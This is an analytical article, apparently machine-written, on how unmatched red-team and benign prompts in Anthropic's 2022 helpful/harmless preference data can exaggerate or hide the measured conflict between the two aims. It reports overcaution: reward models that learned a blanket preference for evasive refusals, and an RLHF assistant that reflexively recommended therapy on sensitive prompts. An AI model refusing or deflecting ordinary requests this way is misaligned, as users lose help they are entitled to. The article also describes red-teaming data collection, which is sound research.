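# Red-team prompts as a confound in measuring the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

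## How unmatched prompts can exaggerate or hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training pushes the assistant toward answers of that kind. Because "prefer" can mean many things, developers often ask about separate aims separately, usually helpfulness and harmlessness. A helpful answer does what the user needs done, while a harmless one avoids offending or injuring anyone and doesn't help a user do so. The two aims can conflict, since no answer to a request for bomb-making instructions is both fully helpful and harmless, but it is harder to say how often they do.

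The best-known evidence of a conflict comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition to each other". They left the meaning of both words largely to their labelers' intuition. The labelers judged helpfulness on benign prompts, which are ordinary requests with no harmful aim, and harmlessness on red-team prompts, which people write to draw a harmful answer from a model. A difference between the two sets of judgments could therefore come from either the question the labelers answered or the prompts they saw.

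The problem still matters because the dataset remains heavily used. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) counted over 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026, and more than 500 public models trained on it.

### Comparisons and reward models

Each item in this training data is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label marking the one the labeler chose. An assistant in training produces far more answers than people could read, so developers first train a reward model, a second model that learns from the comparisons to score any answer. (Bai and colleagues call theirs a preference model.) In the standard method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number, and adjust the model until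 chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. They then use the reward model's scores to train the assistant.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a labeler prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

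Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons. This penalty is large for any comparison where the rejected answer scores well above the chosen one. To test a reward model, researchers hold back some comparisons and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

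Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adding any function of the prompt to every score leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. Training therefore doesn't require a reward model to put a good recipe and a good refusal to help a burglar on a common scale. The model can learn from comparisons about cooking and comparisons about burglary almost independently, provided it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

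### The conflict rate and its noise baseline

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest definition of a conflict. An objective here is the question a labeler answers about a pair of responses, such as which is more helpful or which is more harmful. Two objectives conflict on a pair when their labels differ, once the harmfulness label has been flipped to point to the less harmful response. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on which the helpfulness and harmlessness labels differ.

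A raw conflict rate is misleading on its own, because labelers also disagree when they answer the same question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and two reasonable people may disagree. Bai and colleagues agreed with their labelers on about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also found 63% agreement when GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged pairs under the objective that the original human labeler had used. So roughly 37% of labels differ even when the objective stays the same.

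Suppose a helpfulness labeler and a harmlessness labeler disagree on 45% of pairs. Two labelers with the same objective would still disagree on 37%, so only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the objectives conflict.

Eight points sounds like very little, but noise also shrinks the excess. Say that each objective has a settled answer for every pair, that labelers depart from it at random and independently, and that two labelers who share an objective disagree with probability d. Let c be the share of pairs on which the two settled answers are opposed. On those pairs the labels differ with probability 1 − d, and on the rest with probability d, so the expected disagreement is

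c(1 − d) + (1 − c)d = d + c(1 − 2d).

With d = 0.37, the labels differ on a fraction 0.37 + 0.26c of pairs. Even if the objectives were opposed on every pair, the labels would differ on only 63% of them, an excess of 26 points. An excess of 8 points therefore corresponds to opposed answers on about 31% of pairs. The exact figure is unreliable because real labelers err more on close calls than on clear ones, but taking the 8 points at face value would still understate the conflict by a good deal.

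### Why separate prompts leave the conflict rate open

All of this requires pairs labeled for both helpfulness and harmlessness. No such pairs exist when labelers judge helpfulness only on benign prompts and harmlessness only on red-team prompts.

If a dataset has 1,000 benign pairs labeled only for helpfulness and 1,000 red-team pairs labeled only for harmlessness, the data alone allow any conflict rate from 0 to 1. The rate is 0 if every missing label matches the recorded label for that pair, and 1 if every missing label is the opposite. Both cases, and any mixture of them, are consistent with all the recorded judgments. Collecting more pairs in the same way would not narrow the range.

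Judging existing pairs again under the other objective would narrow the range of possible conflict rates. If a share s of the pairs ends up with both labels, and the labels conflict on a share k of those, the overall conflict rate must lie between sk and sk + (1 − s). With a tenth of the pairs relabeled and conflict on 30% of that tenth, the bounds are 3% and 93%, which are still nearly useless as a guarantee. But if the relabeled tenth is a random draw from both kinds of prompt, 30% is a sound estimate for the whole, so how the pairs are chosen for relabeling matters more than how many are chosen.

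When labelers write their own prompts, the prompts can become a confound, a factor that varies together with the labeling objective so that the effects of the two cannot be told apart. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem using a prompt X, two answers Y and Y′, a labeling objective C and a label L. Measuring the conflict means asking how L would change if C switched from helpfulness to harmlessness while X, Y and Y′ stayed fixed. In these datasets C influences L, as it should, but it also influences X, because a person told to provoke bad behavior writes different prompts from a person told to ask for help. The prompts in turn shape the answers, since a model replies to a question about burglary differently than to one about bread. Comparing labels across the two objectives therefore also compares different prompts and answers.

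The same problem arises in cases that don't involve harm. In one of their examples, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also happen to like jargon. A reward model trained on these experts' choices cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the readers' own taste for jargon.

Overlap would make the comparison possible, meaning that each labeling objective is applied to every type of prompt at least some of the time. Formally, every combination of prompt and answers must have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 under each objective. No text dataset meets that literally, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require overlap in underlying features instead, such as the topic of the prompt or the tone of the answer. In one of their examples, one group of labelers judges helpfulness on requests for assistance and another judges harmlessness on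 prompts designed to elicit harm. They conclude that, without overlap, predicting what the first group would choose on the second group's prompts is infeasible. They then tested this by loosening the link between prompt and objective in steps. Their conditions, they note, are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so someone willing to assume that preferences carry over from one kind of prompt to another in some known way can still get an answer, but it will depend on that assumption.

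Overlap does not require two labels on every pair. If some labelers judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness across many similar requests about locks, a model could estimate, for a given pair, the probability a that a helpfulness labeler picks the first answer and the probability b that a harmlessness labeler does. The probability that two independent labelers, one of each kind, disagree is then a(1 − b) + b(1 − a), which can be estimated even if nobody has judged that pair twice.

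### An exaggerated conflict

Researchers usually train a reward model on one half of the data, test it on the other half, and read the result as a measure of conflict. An invented example shows how this can go wrong.

Suppose a reward model is trained only on red-team pairs. In nearly all of them, the less harmful answer is the evasive one, which avoids harm by declining or failing to engage, without explaining why or offering anything useful. The simplest rule that fits the data is that evasive answers are better, so the model learns that rule. Bai and colleagues thought something close to this happened in their own training. They wrote that responding with something like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on red-team prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward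 model can learn. If every rejected answer complies with a harmful request, the model has no examples from which to learn that complying with a harmless request is different.

Suppose we then test the model on 100 benign pairs labeled for helpfulness. In 60 of them, one answer is evasive and the other engages with the request, and the labelers always prefer the engaged answer. The model gets all 60 wrong. In the other 40, neither answer is evasive, so the rule doesn't apply and the model gets 20 right by chance. Its accuracy is 20%, whereas a model that had learned something irrelevant to helpfulness would have scored 50%. Read naively, this difference looks like strong evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

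Yet no harmlessness labeler would object to the engaged answers, which are recipes and cover letters. Accuracy is 20% because a rule that worked well on red-team prompts was applied to prompts where it makes no sense. Below-chance accuracy can come from opposed judgments or from a crude rule applied where it doesn't fit, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone. If harmlessness labelers were forced to choose on these 60 pairs, they would choose at random, which would give a raw conflict rate of about 50%. Two harmlessness labelers would disagree with each other just as often, so the excess over that baseline is zero.

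The example is invented, but its pattern is plausible. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on the helpful half of Anthropic's dataset, the harmless half, or both. On the easy and hard pairs from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary requests, the harmless-only models averaged about 18% and 16%, while the helpful-only models averaged 87% and 96%. AlpacaEval pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's, so a preference for short or plain answers could explain those scores as well as a preference for evasive ones could. XSTest gives more direct evidence because it includes harmless questions with alarming wording to detect over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Harmless-only models preferred the right answer in 99% of the cases that called for a refusal but only 6% of those that called for a response. They seem to have learned a general rule to refuse rather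 than how to judge harm.

Another result fits the same reading. On adversarial test pairs, where the worse answer is superficially more attractive, the harmless-only models scored between 64% and 74%, and the helpful-only models between 21% and 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. They may be right, but a model that has only learned to give forthcoming answers lower scores would also do well on a test where the forthcoming answer is always the wrong one.

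### A hidden conflict

The same design can also produce the opposite error. A second invented example also has 100 benign pairs and 100 red-team pairs. If labelers judged every pair under both objectives, the two labels would differ on none of the benign pairs and on 70 of the red-team pairs, because the more useful answer to a burglar, for example, is usually the more harmful one. The true conflict rate is therefore 70 out of 200, or 35%.

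As before, the dataset has only helpfulness labels for the benign pairs and only harmlessness labels for the red-team pairs. This time, one reward model trains on both halves and learns to tell the two types of prompt apart, scoring answers to benign prompts by helpfulness and answers to red-team prompts by harmlessness. The Bradley-Terry formula allows this because it only compares answers to the same prompt. The model scores perfectly on both test halves, and an observer could reasonably conclude that the two aims are compatible.

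| Invented example: accuracy of the type-recognizing model | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 100% (tested) | 100% (no labels to test on) |
| Red-team prompts | 30% (no labels to test on) | 100% (tested) |

The whole conflict sits in the lower left cell, and the dataset has no labels there.

Bai and colleagues thought their own models might essentially learn to "first classify the data" and then choose a score accordingly. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on both halves of Anthropic's dataset judged responses to red-team prompts by harm and responses to benign prompts by helpfulness. They were studying hidden context, which is information that affects a label but that the reward model never sees. They had expected the dataset's labeling objective to be a good example, but the models could infer the objective from the prompts.

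A developer may want a model to recognize the prompt type, since a good assistant should treat harmful and harmless requests differently. But the model's success at this doesn't measure how much helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. If a prompt is borderline, meaning that its wording or subject looks risky but its aim is harmless or unclear, its treatment will depend on which type the model happens to assign it.

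The two errors distort different measurements, so they do not cancel out. Training on one half of the data and testing on the other tends to exaggerate the conflict, while training and testing on both halves tends to hide it. A single dataset can produce both results, so a reader's impression can depend on which one a paper presents first.

### Three meanings of "conflict"

Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "conflict", "tension" and "trade-off" for at least three different things, and often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

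The narrowest sense of conflict is opposed labels on the same pair, which is what the conflict rate counts. It depends on the people judging, their instructions and the answers they compare, and it involves no trained model. In the setup of Vu and colleagues, a learner may ask for the label of any pair under any objective, so opposed labels can be observed directly. They also found that discarding all such pairs can lose useful training signal and make the resulting model worse, which suggests that the pairs are more than labeling mistakes.

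Interference occurs when a model trained on both objectives does worse than a specialist at the specialist's task. Opposed labels can cause it, but so can a shortage of capacity. Bai and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance from mixing the two kinds of data. The labels do not depend on the size of the model trained on them, so the part of the interference that shrinks with size must have another cause.

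Tanwar and Atanasova make the most detailed case that the two objectives interfere with each other. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the joint model also got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Random guessing on two-answer items would give 50%. They also traced both objectives partly to the same internal units, under 5% of the total, and found that copying activity into the joint model from the helpful-only model and from the harmless-only model pushed it in opposite directions.

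The low shares are less serious than they look, at least on the helpfulness tasks, where the joint models were about as accurate as the helpful-only models. They scored 88% and 94% on the AlpacaEval pairs, against 87% and 96%, and 21% to 43% on the adversarial pairs, against 21% to 41%. The joint models kept only 24% to 48% of the correct judgments on the adversarial pairs, where the harmless-only models had done well. A model that recognizes an ordinary request and applies the helpfulness rule to it would produce this pattern. That explains only part of the loss, because the joint models also kept only about 40% of the correct judgments on tests of factuality and precise instruction-following, where neither the helpful-only nor the harmless-only models had done well. On the harmlessness tasks, the joint models kept 87% of the correct judgments about offensive requests but only 43% of those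 about dangerous ones, so if they were recognizing prompt types, they did so imperfectly. These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and larger ones might do better.

Two objectives do not necessarily interfere with each other. *ORPG* (2026) tracks the direction in which each objective would change an assistant's parameters at each training step. The directions for usefulness and harmlessness were broadly similar through most of training. Switching off the part of the method that resolves conflicts between them lowered the final usefulness reward only from 1.522 to 1.492, and the harmlessness reward from 2.005 to 1.999.

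The third meaning is that making the finished assistant more helpful makes it less harmless, or the reverse. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the typical pattern, in which assistants trained on one objective alone score highest on it and poorly on the other. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) draws the trade-off as a Pareto frontier, a line along which neither score can rise without the other falling. In *GD²PO* (2026), by contrast, the useful and harmless scores tend to rise together during training.

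These findings are compatible. An assistant that starts far below the frontier can improve on both scores for a long time before it has to give up one for the other, so rising curves do not show that no trade-off exists. The frontier also depends on the training method, the prompts and the scoring models. If the harmlessness scoring model gives evasive answers higher scores, an assistant trained against it will lose helpfulness to raise its harmlessness score, even on prompts where no labeler would have seen a conflict between the two.

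## How Anthropic collected its helpful and harmless comparisons in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic built the dataset from chat sessions. A crowdworker typed a message to one of the company's language models, read two candidate replies and picked one. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, and the worker typed the next message. Each choice produced one comparison, and a typical conversation produced about four. The researchers ran two versions of the task, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with nearly the same screen for both.

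The helpfulness and harmlessness versions differed in the question workers were asked, the prompts, where the workers' choices led the conversation, and the models that wrote the answers.

### Two tasks and two questions

In the helpfulness version, workers asked the model for help with any text task, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a decision, and picked the "more helpful and honest" reply. In a longer page of instructions, Anthropic told them to look for a "thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help and to be strict about invented facts. In one example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta and the model answers $317. Anthropic called this "a terrible response" because the model had no access to fares. The helpfulness label therefore also covers a good deal of honesty.

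*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-team version, which carried the heading "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Before each conversation, workers wrote a short description of the attack they had in mind. They then tried to get the model to produce "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. The instructions asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic. After the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic did not define "harmful" for the workers, because Ganguli and colleagues considered the concept too complex and subjective, and relied on each worker's choice between the replies.

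The two sets of instructions produced very different conversations. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit from McGill University and the Mila institute, found only one topic in both halves, which was the ordinary back-and-forth of talking to an assistant. Not every red-team prompt was hostile, however; one worker asked whether time flows only forward.

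### Traces of each aim in the other label

The helpfulness labels also reflected judgments about harm. The helpfulness instructions said that the assistant should never condone "obviously bad or illegal behavior" and should "politely refuse" anything highly inappropriate. A worker who followed them would mark a polite refusal as the *more helpful* answer to a request for bomb-making instructions.

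The invented burglar example above assumed that a helpfulness labeler would usually choose the answer that helps the burglar. Under Anthropic's written instructions, the labeler might well have chosen the refusal, and the helpfulness and harmlessness labels would then have agreed. The dataset doesn't show how workers would have applied those instructions to red-team prompts, because nobody asked them which response to those prompts was more helpful.

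Partway through the project, Anthropic also sent its regular workers a list of suggestions over Slack. For helpfulness, it suggested "sensitive/bad-seeming tasks", such as turning an angry email full of curses into a friendly one, to "more precisely differentiate helpfulness and harmlessness". This looks like an early attempt at overlap, since it had people judge helpfulness on borderline prompts. For harmlessness, Anthropic suggested nonsense questions, such as why machine screws are important when cooking pasta, and told workers they could count factual errors as harmful. On prompts like these the two questions nearly coincide, because an accurate answer is both more helpful and less harmful. Such prompts are probably a small part of the data, because the message went out late and few people received it.

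The red-team instructions may themselves mix helpfulness with harmlessness. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints them, and one suggested goal is to make the assistant say "inappropriate and unhelpful things". If workers had applied that phrase when choosing between replies, they would have marked useless answers as harmful, and the harm label would have partly measured unhelpfulness. But the phrase describes what workers should try to provoke, and when comparing replies they only had to choose the more harmful one. Chehbouni and colleagues later found that many of the answers on the harmless side were useless, so workers don't seem to have given uselessness much weight compared with offensive or dangerous content.

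### Conversations that improved and conversations that got worse

Researchers can flip a harm label to mark the less harmful reply without losing any information about that pair, but flipping it doesn't change the later turns. Each conversation continued from the picked reply, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-team conversations, in which the more harmful reply was picked, tended to get worse.

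Suppose a worker asks how to break into a car. One reply declines and explains why, and the other recommends a coat hanger. The worker picks the second, so the next comparison comes after the assistant has already agreed to help. When the preference is later flipped, the refusal is labeled as the better reply, but the conversation never continues from it. A model trained on this data has no example of how a good assistant responds when a user pushes back against a refusal.

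Bai and colleagues use "prompt" to mean the whole conversation up to the reply. From the second turn onward, the prompts in the helpful and harmless halves of the data therefore differ in the assistant's earlier replies as well as in the user's messages. Matching the opening requests would remove only part of the confound.

Ganguli and colleagues give two reasons for the procedure. Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances per turn to catch the model misbehaving, and workers' choices produced the labeled pairs needed to train a reward model. The second reason would apply equally if workers had picked the less harmful reply. Bai and colleagues add that they wanted people to be able to "fully trick and exploit" the models, which suited other work at the company on harmfulness.

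In early versions of the experiment, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harm while also picking the least harmful reply. Workers occasionally found this confusing, understandably, since each pick would have undone some of their own attack. The confusion often led to errors in the data.

### Where the answers came from

Three kinds of model wrote the answers. The base model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it to imitate the way it behaved when shown sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the next stage, which used rejection sampling, a model wrote several replies, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first batch of comparisons selected high-scoring ones to show the worker. Finally, Anthropic deployed models trained with human feedback and replaced them roughly weekly for about five weeks.

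| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Later trained models | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

About 95% of the red-team comparisons come from the base model, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. Most red-team comparisons are therefore between two unfiltered answers from the weakest of the three sources, while most helpfulness comparisons are between answers from an improved one. The source affects how hard a comparison is to predict. One of Anthropic's later reward models predicted 74% of the base comparisons correctly, but 67% of those from the latest models. Comparing accuracy on the red-team and helpfulness data without controlling for the source mixes the effect of the aim (helpfulness or harmlessness) with that of answer quality.

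This difference is the easiest to remove. A researcher can keep only the base comparisons, which are almost evenly split. But the prompts, the questions and the direction of the conversations will still differ.

Red-teamers also attacked the better models. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, including 3,081 on the largest model trained with human feedback. But they trained their harmlessness scorer on comparisons from the 17,739 attacks against the 52-billion-parameter model guided only by the sample dialogues.

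Bai and colleagues also discarded every comparison, from both halves, in which the worker marked the weakest preference for a reply. For the helpfulness half, they told workers to choose a button near the middle when two replies were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. The filter would therefore have removed some helpfulness pairs in which neither reply was good.

### Who judged, and how well they agreed

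Anthropic hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and Upwork, a site for freelancers. A select group of about 30 workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A second group, all from Mechanical Turk, worked less regularly and mostly on red-teaming. Ganguli and colleagues reported that the whole red team had 324 people in the United States, of whom about 50 produced roughly 80% of the attacks.

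Somewhat different groups of workers therefore judged the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The published surveys support this. Bai and colleagues report the demographics of 115 "general workers", and Ganguli and colleagues report nearly identical counts for 115 red-team members, so these are almost certainly the same people. The groups overlapped, because the select workers received suggestions for both tasks, but a difference between helpfulness and harm labels could still partly reflect a difference between the people who gave them.

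The pay scheme also shaped the prompts. Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, so they could earn more per hour by working faster. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed only the letter and the group. A reward model could learn a very narrow rule that handles a large batch of such prompts.

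The researchers chose workers by spot-checking their writing and did not test their labels. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Researchers and workers agreed 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. This suggests that their guess was optimistic, though they suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The sample came from a test set that contained both kinds of comparison, so readers can't tell from this figure whether the helpfulness labels or the harm labels were noisier. The researchers also had workers review one another's conversations, but these reviews were a bad guide to quality because people who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores.

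Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 attacks and rate how far the attacker had succeeded. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 across the reviewers' ratings and the attacker's own. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Rating a whole conversation is a slightly different task from choosing between two replies, but people who disagree this much about whether an attack worked probably don't share one idea of harm.

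### How easily a model can tell the halves apart

A reward model can hide the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness by treating different types of prompt differently, but only if it can tell them apart. Bai and colleagues tested this for another purpose, which was to learn whether an assistant that had never seen a harmful request could reject one simply because it looked unlike ordinary requests.

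They fed helpfulness prompts to a language model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. From these they calculated an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary together. A new prompt with activations x then received the score

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x − μ),

where D is a version of the covariance matrix with only its diagonal entries. The first term is the prompt's squared distance from typical helpfulness prompts, allowing for the correlations between activations. The second is the same distance with the correlations ignored. A high score marks a prompt whose *combination* of activations is unusual for a request for help.

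The researchers summarized the results with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen red-team prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen helpfulness prompt. A detector that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. With no harmful examples, the best detector reached about 0.85.

Anthropic's researchers then gave the detector ten red-team examples. They duplicated these to match the number of helpfulness prompts and trained a linear classifier on the activations. The AUROC rose to 0.94 for the largest model, and a model with 13 million parameters, thousands of times smaller, reached 0.86.

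A reward model trained on both halves is trained on tens of thousands of red-team comparisons, far more data than this detector had. But each prompt includes the earlier turns, so some of the separation may come from the harmful replies that workers had already picked.

### Anthropic's warning to other teams

Bai and colleagues recognized part of the problem. They wrote that picking the more harmful reply was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior", and that the difference between the two halves of the data had made it difficult to train models that were both helpful and harmless. They thought models learned from the red-team data what not to do, but little about how to respond well to a harmful request. They wanted an assistant that could act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. Models have few chances to learn this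 from conversations that always continue from the worse reply.

Anthropic's researchers advised other teams to have workers mainly pick the replies that move a conversation in a beneficial direction. They planned to do the same, with clearer instructions to prevent the earlier confusion. They thought the way they had collected the data caused part of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in their results, but they still expected the tension to be real.

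Their advice would correct the direction of the conversations and would probably add better answers to the red-team half, but it would leave the link between prompt and question in place.

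## What Anthropic's 2022 experiments measured

Bai and colleagues looked for a conflict at two stages of training. They trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and used reward models trained on both to train assistants. Both stages relied on unmatched prompts, so each result could reflect a real conflict or just the way Anthropic collected its data. Some results support one explanation more than the other, but several fit both equally well.

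### Training on one half and testing on the other

Anthropic's main dataset had about 42,000 red-team comparisons, so Bai and colleagues made every training set that size and varied the share of helpfulness comparisons from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested each on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

Models trained on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data scored "far below random chance" on the other kind. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't state them in the text, and it presents them as evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness are "anti-correlated objectives".

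Pushing a harmlessness model far below chance on ordinary requests would take a great deal of real conflict. Two labelers with the same objective disagree on about 37% of pairs. If each departs from the settled answer independently with probability e, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.37, so e is about 0.245. A model that always picked the settled answer would match about 75% of the labels, close to the 74% that one of Anthropic's later reward models achieved on the base comparisons.

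Suppose a model has learned harmlessness perfectly, and we test it on benign pairs labeled for helpfulness. Let c be the share of pairs on which the settled harmlessness answer is the opposite of the settled helpfulness answer, and s the share on which they agree. On the remaining pairs neither answer is more harmful, so the model guesses. Its expected accuracy is

0.245c + 0.755s + 0.5(1 − c − s) = 0.5 − 0.255(c − s).

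For an accuracy of 40%, c would have to exceed s by 39 percentage points, so the more helpful answer would have to be the more harmful one on well over a third of ordinary requests, such as editing an essay or planning a trip. That seems implausible to me. A crude preference for evasive answers explains the result more easily, and such a rule scored 20% in the invented example.

The real-conflict explanation could still hold if saying nothing is always a little safer than saying something. A labeler choosing the less harmful of two essay edits might then consistently pick the evasive answer, and c would be large. The original data can't test this, because nobody judged the benign pairs for harm. Researchers at Berkeley and MIT later added some of the missing labels.

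The opposite test, with a helpfulness model judging red-team pairs, is harder to interpret. The more useful answer to a would-be burglar is usually the more harmful one, so a real conflict would produce a score below chance. The collection design would too, because in a dataset of only ordinary requests, forthcoming answers mostly win and good refusals are rare. The helpful-only models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on the same dataset behaved this way on XSTest. They preferred the right answer in 91% of the cases that called for a response but only 12% of those that called for a refusal. The helpfulness labelers might have chosen the refusals in the red-team pairs, since Anthropic's instructions favored them, but few of their prompts could have taught a model to do the same.

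### Mixing the two kinds of comparison

Reward models trained on some of each kind did much better. For the larger models, average accuracy across the two test sets changed steeply when the training data was close to all-helpful or all-harmless, and was fairly flat in between. The smaller models' accuracy changed more gradually and had a distinct peak in the middle, so it depended more on the proportions.

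Each 10% step replaced 4,200 comparisons of one kind with 4,200 of the other. Part of any loss therefore comes from having less relevant data. For models trained on helpfulness alone, Bai and colleagues fitted the rough formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Cutting D from 42,000 to 4,200 lowers the predicted accuracy by 1.5 points if the logarithm is base ten, or 3.5 points if it is natural (the paper doesn't specify). A mixture with only 10% helpfulness data should therefore cost a few points of helpfulness accuracy even if the objectives never conflict.

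The flat middle of the curve is also weak evidence against a conflict. A model that could "first classify the data", as Bai and colleagues suggested, would score well on both test sets even if the objectives were opposed on every red-team pair. They thought larger models might do better because those models were better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones, which fits the results of their detection experiment.

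They also varied how much each kind of comparison counted in training. The reward model minimized

L(total) = L(helpfulness) + λ · L(harmlessness),

where each L is the penalty for wrong predictions on that kind of comparison, and λ was 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. The average of the two accuracies was higher at λ = 2 or 3 than at λ = 1. That may have little to do with conflict. The dataset without the later trained models' answers had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so if each L is a sum over comparisons, the two kinds carry equal weight at λ ≈ 2.2.

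Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 points in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5 points in the 52-billion-parameter one. Both models learned from the same labels, so the extra 5.9 points reflect the small model's limits. The remaining 1.5 points may not come from conflict either, because giving one task ten times the weight can make a model fit any other task less closely. But as with the mixtures, a small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out a large conflict in the labels.

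Tanwar and Atanasova's published numbers provide a check, though on smaller models. They trained their joint models on all the comparisons, so mixing the two kinds did not reduce the amount of either.

| Model | Helpful-only, tested on helpfulness data | Harmless-only, tested on harmlessness data | Joint, tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
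| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In the SmolLM2 family, the gap between the joint model and the higher average of the two specialists shrinks from about 6 points to 4 and then to 1 as model size increases. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend, with gaps of about 5, 3.5 and 6 points, although results for the large joint model varied much more between runs. Evidently, size alone doesn't remove the interference. SmolLM2 is the newer family, and perhaps how well a model understands the prompt matters more than how many parameters it has.

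The reward models' confidence provides further but weaker evidence. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness predicted the labels with about the right confidence, while joint models, trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right more often than their score gaps implied. Tanwar and Atanasova likewise found that joint models' scores clustered closer to zero, even on pairs they ranked correctly. Under-confidence suggests that the labels were more predictable than the models had learned, as they would be if the models often failed to distinguish the two types of prompt. Inconsistent labels would instead make low confidence appropriate.

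### An assistant that recommended therapy

Anthropic's next step was to train assistants by reinforcement learning. An assistant wrote one reply to each prompt, a reward model scored the reply, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. The full reward was

r(total) = r(reward model) − 0.001 · D,

where D measures how far the assistant's replies have drifted from those of the model it started as. D was typically below 100, so the drift penalty was usually less than 0.1 points, very little beside the one-point lead that gives an answer a 73% chance of winning. In practice, almost nothing but the reward model's score restrained the assistant.

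Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wrote that this "greatly limited these models' utility".

To diagnose the problem, Anthropic's researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant and tracked its reward scores on held-out prompts. For each type of prompt, they compared these scores with the same reward model's scores for the replies in the comparison data. On red-team prompts, the assistant's average score was in the upper tail of the scores for those replies. On helpfulness prompts, its average was well within the usual range. The researchers concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and probably under-optimized helpfulness. They expected such an assistant to be very difficult to red-team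 but not very helpful.

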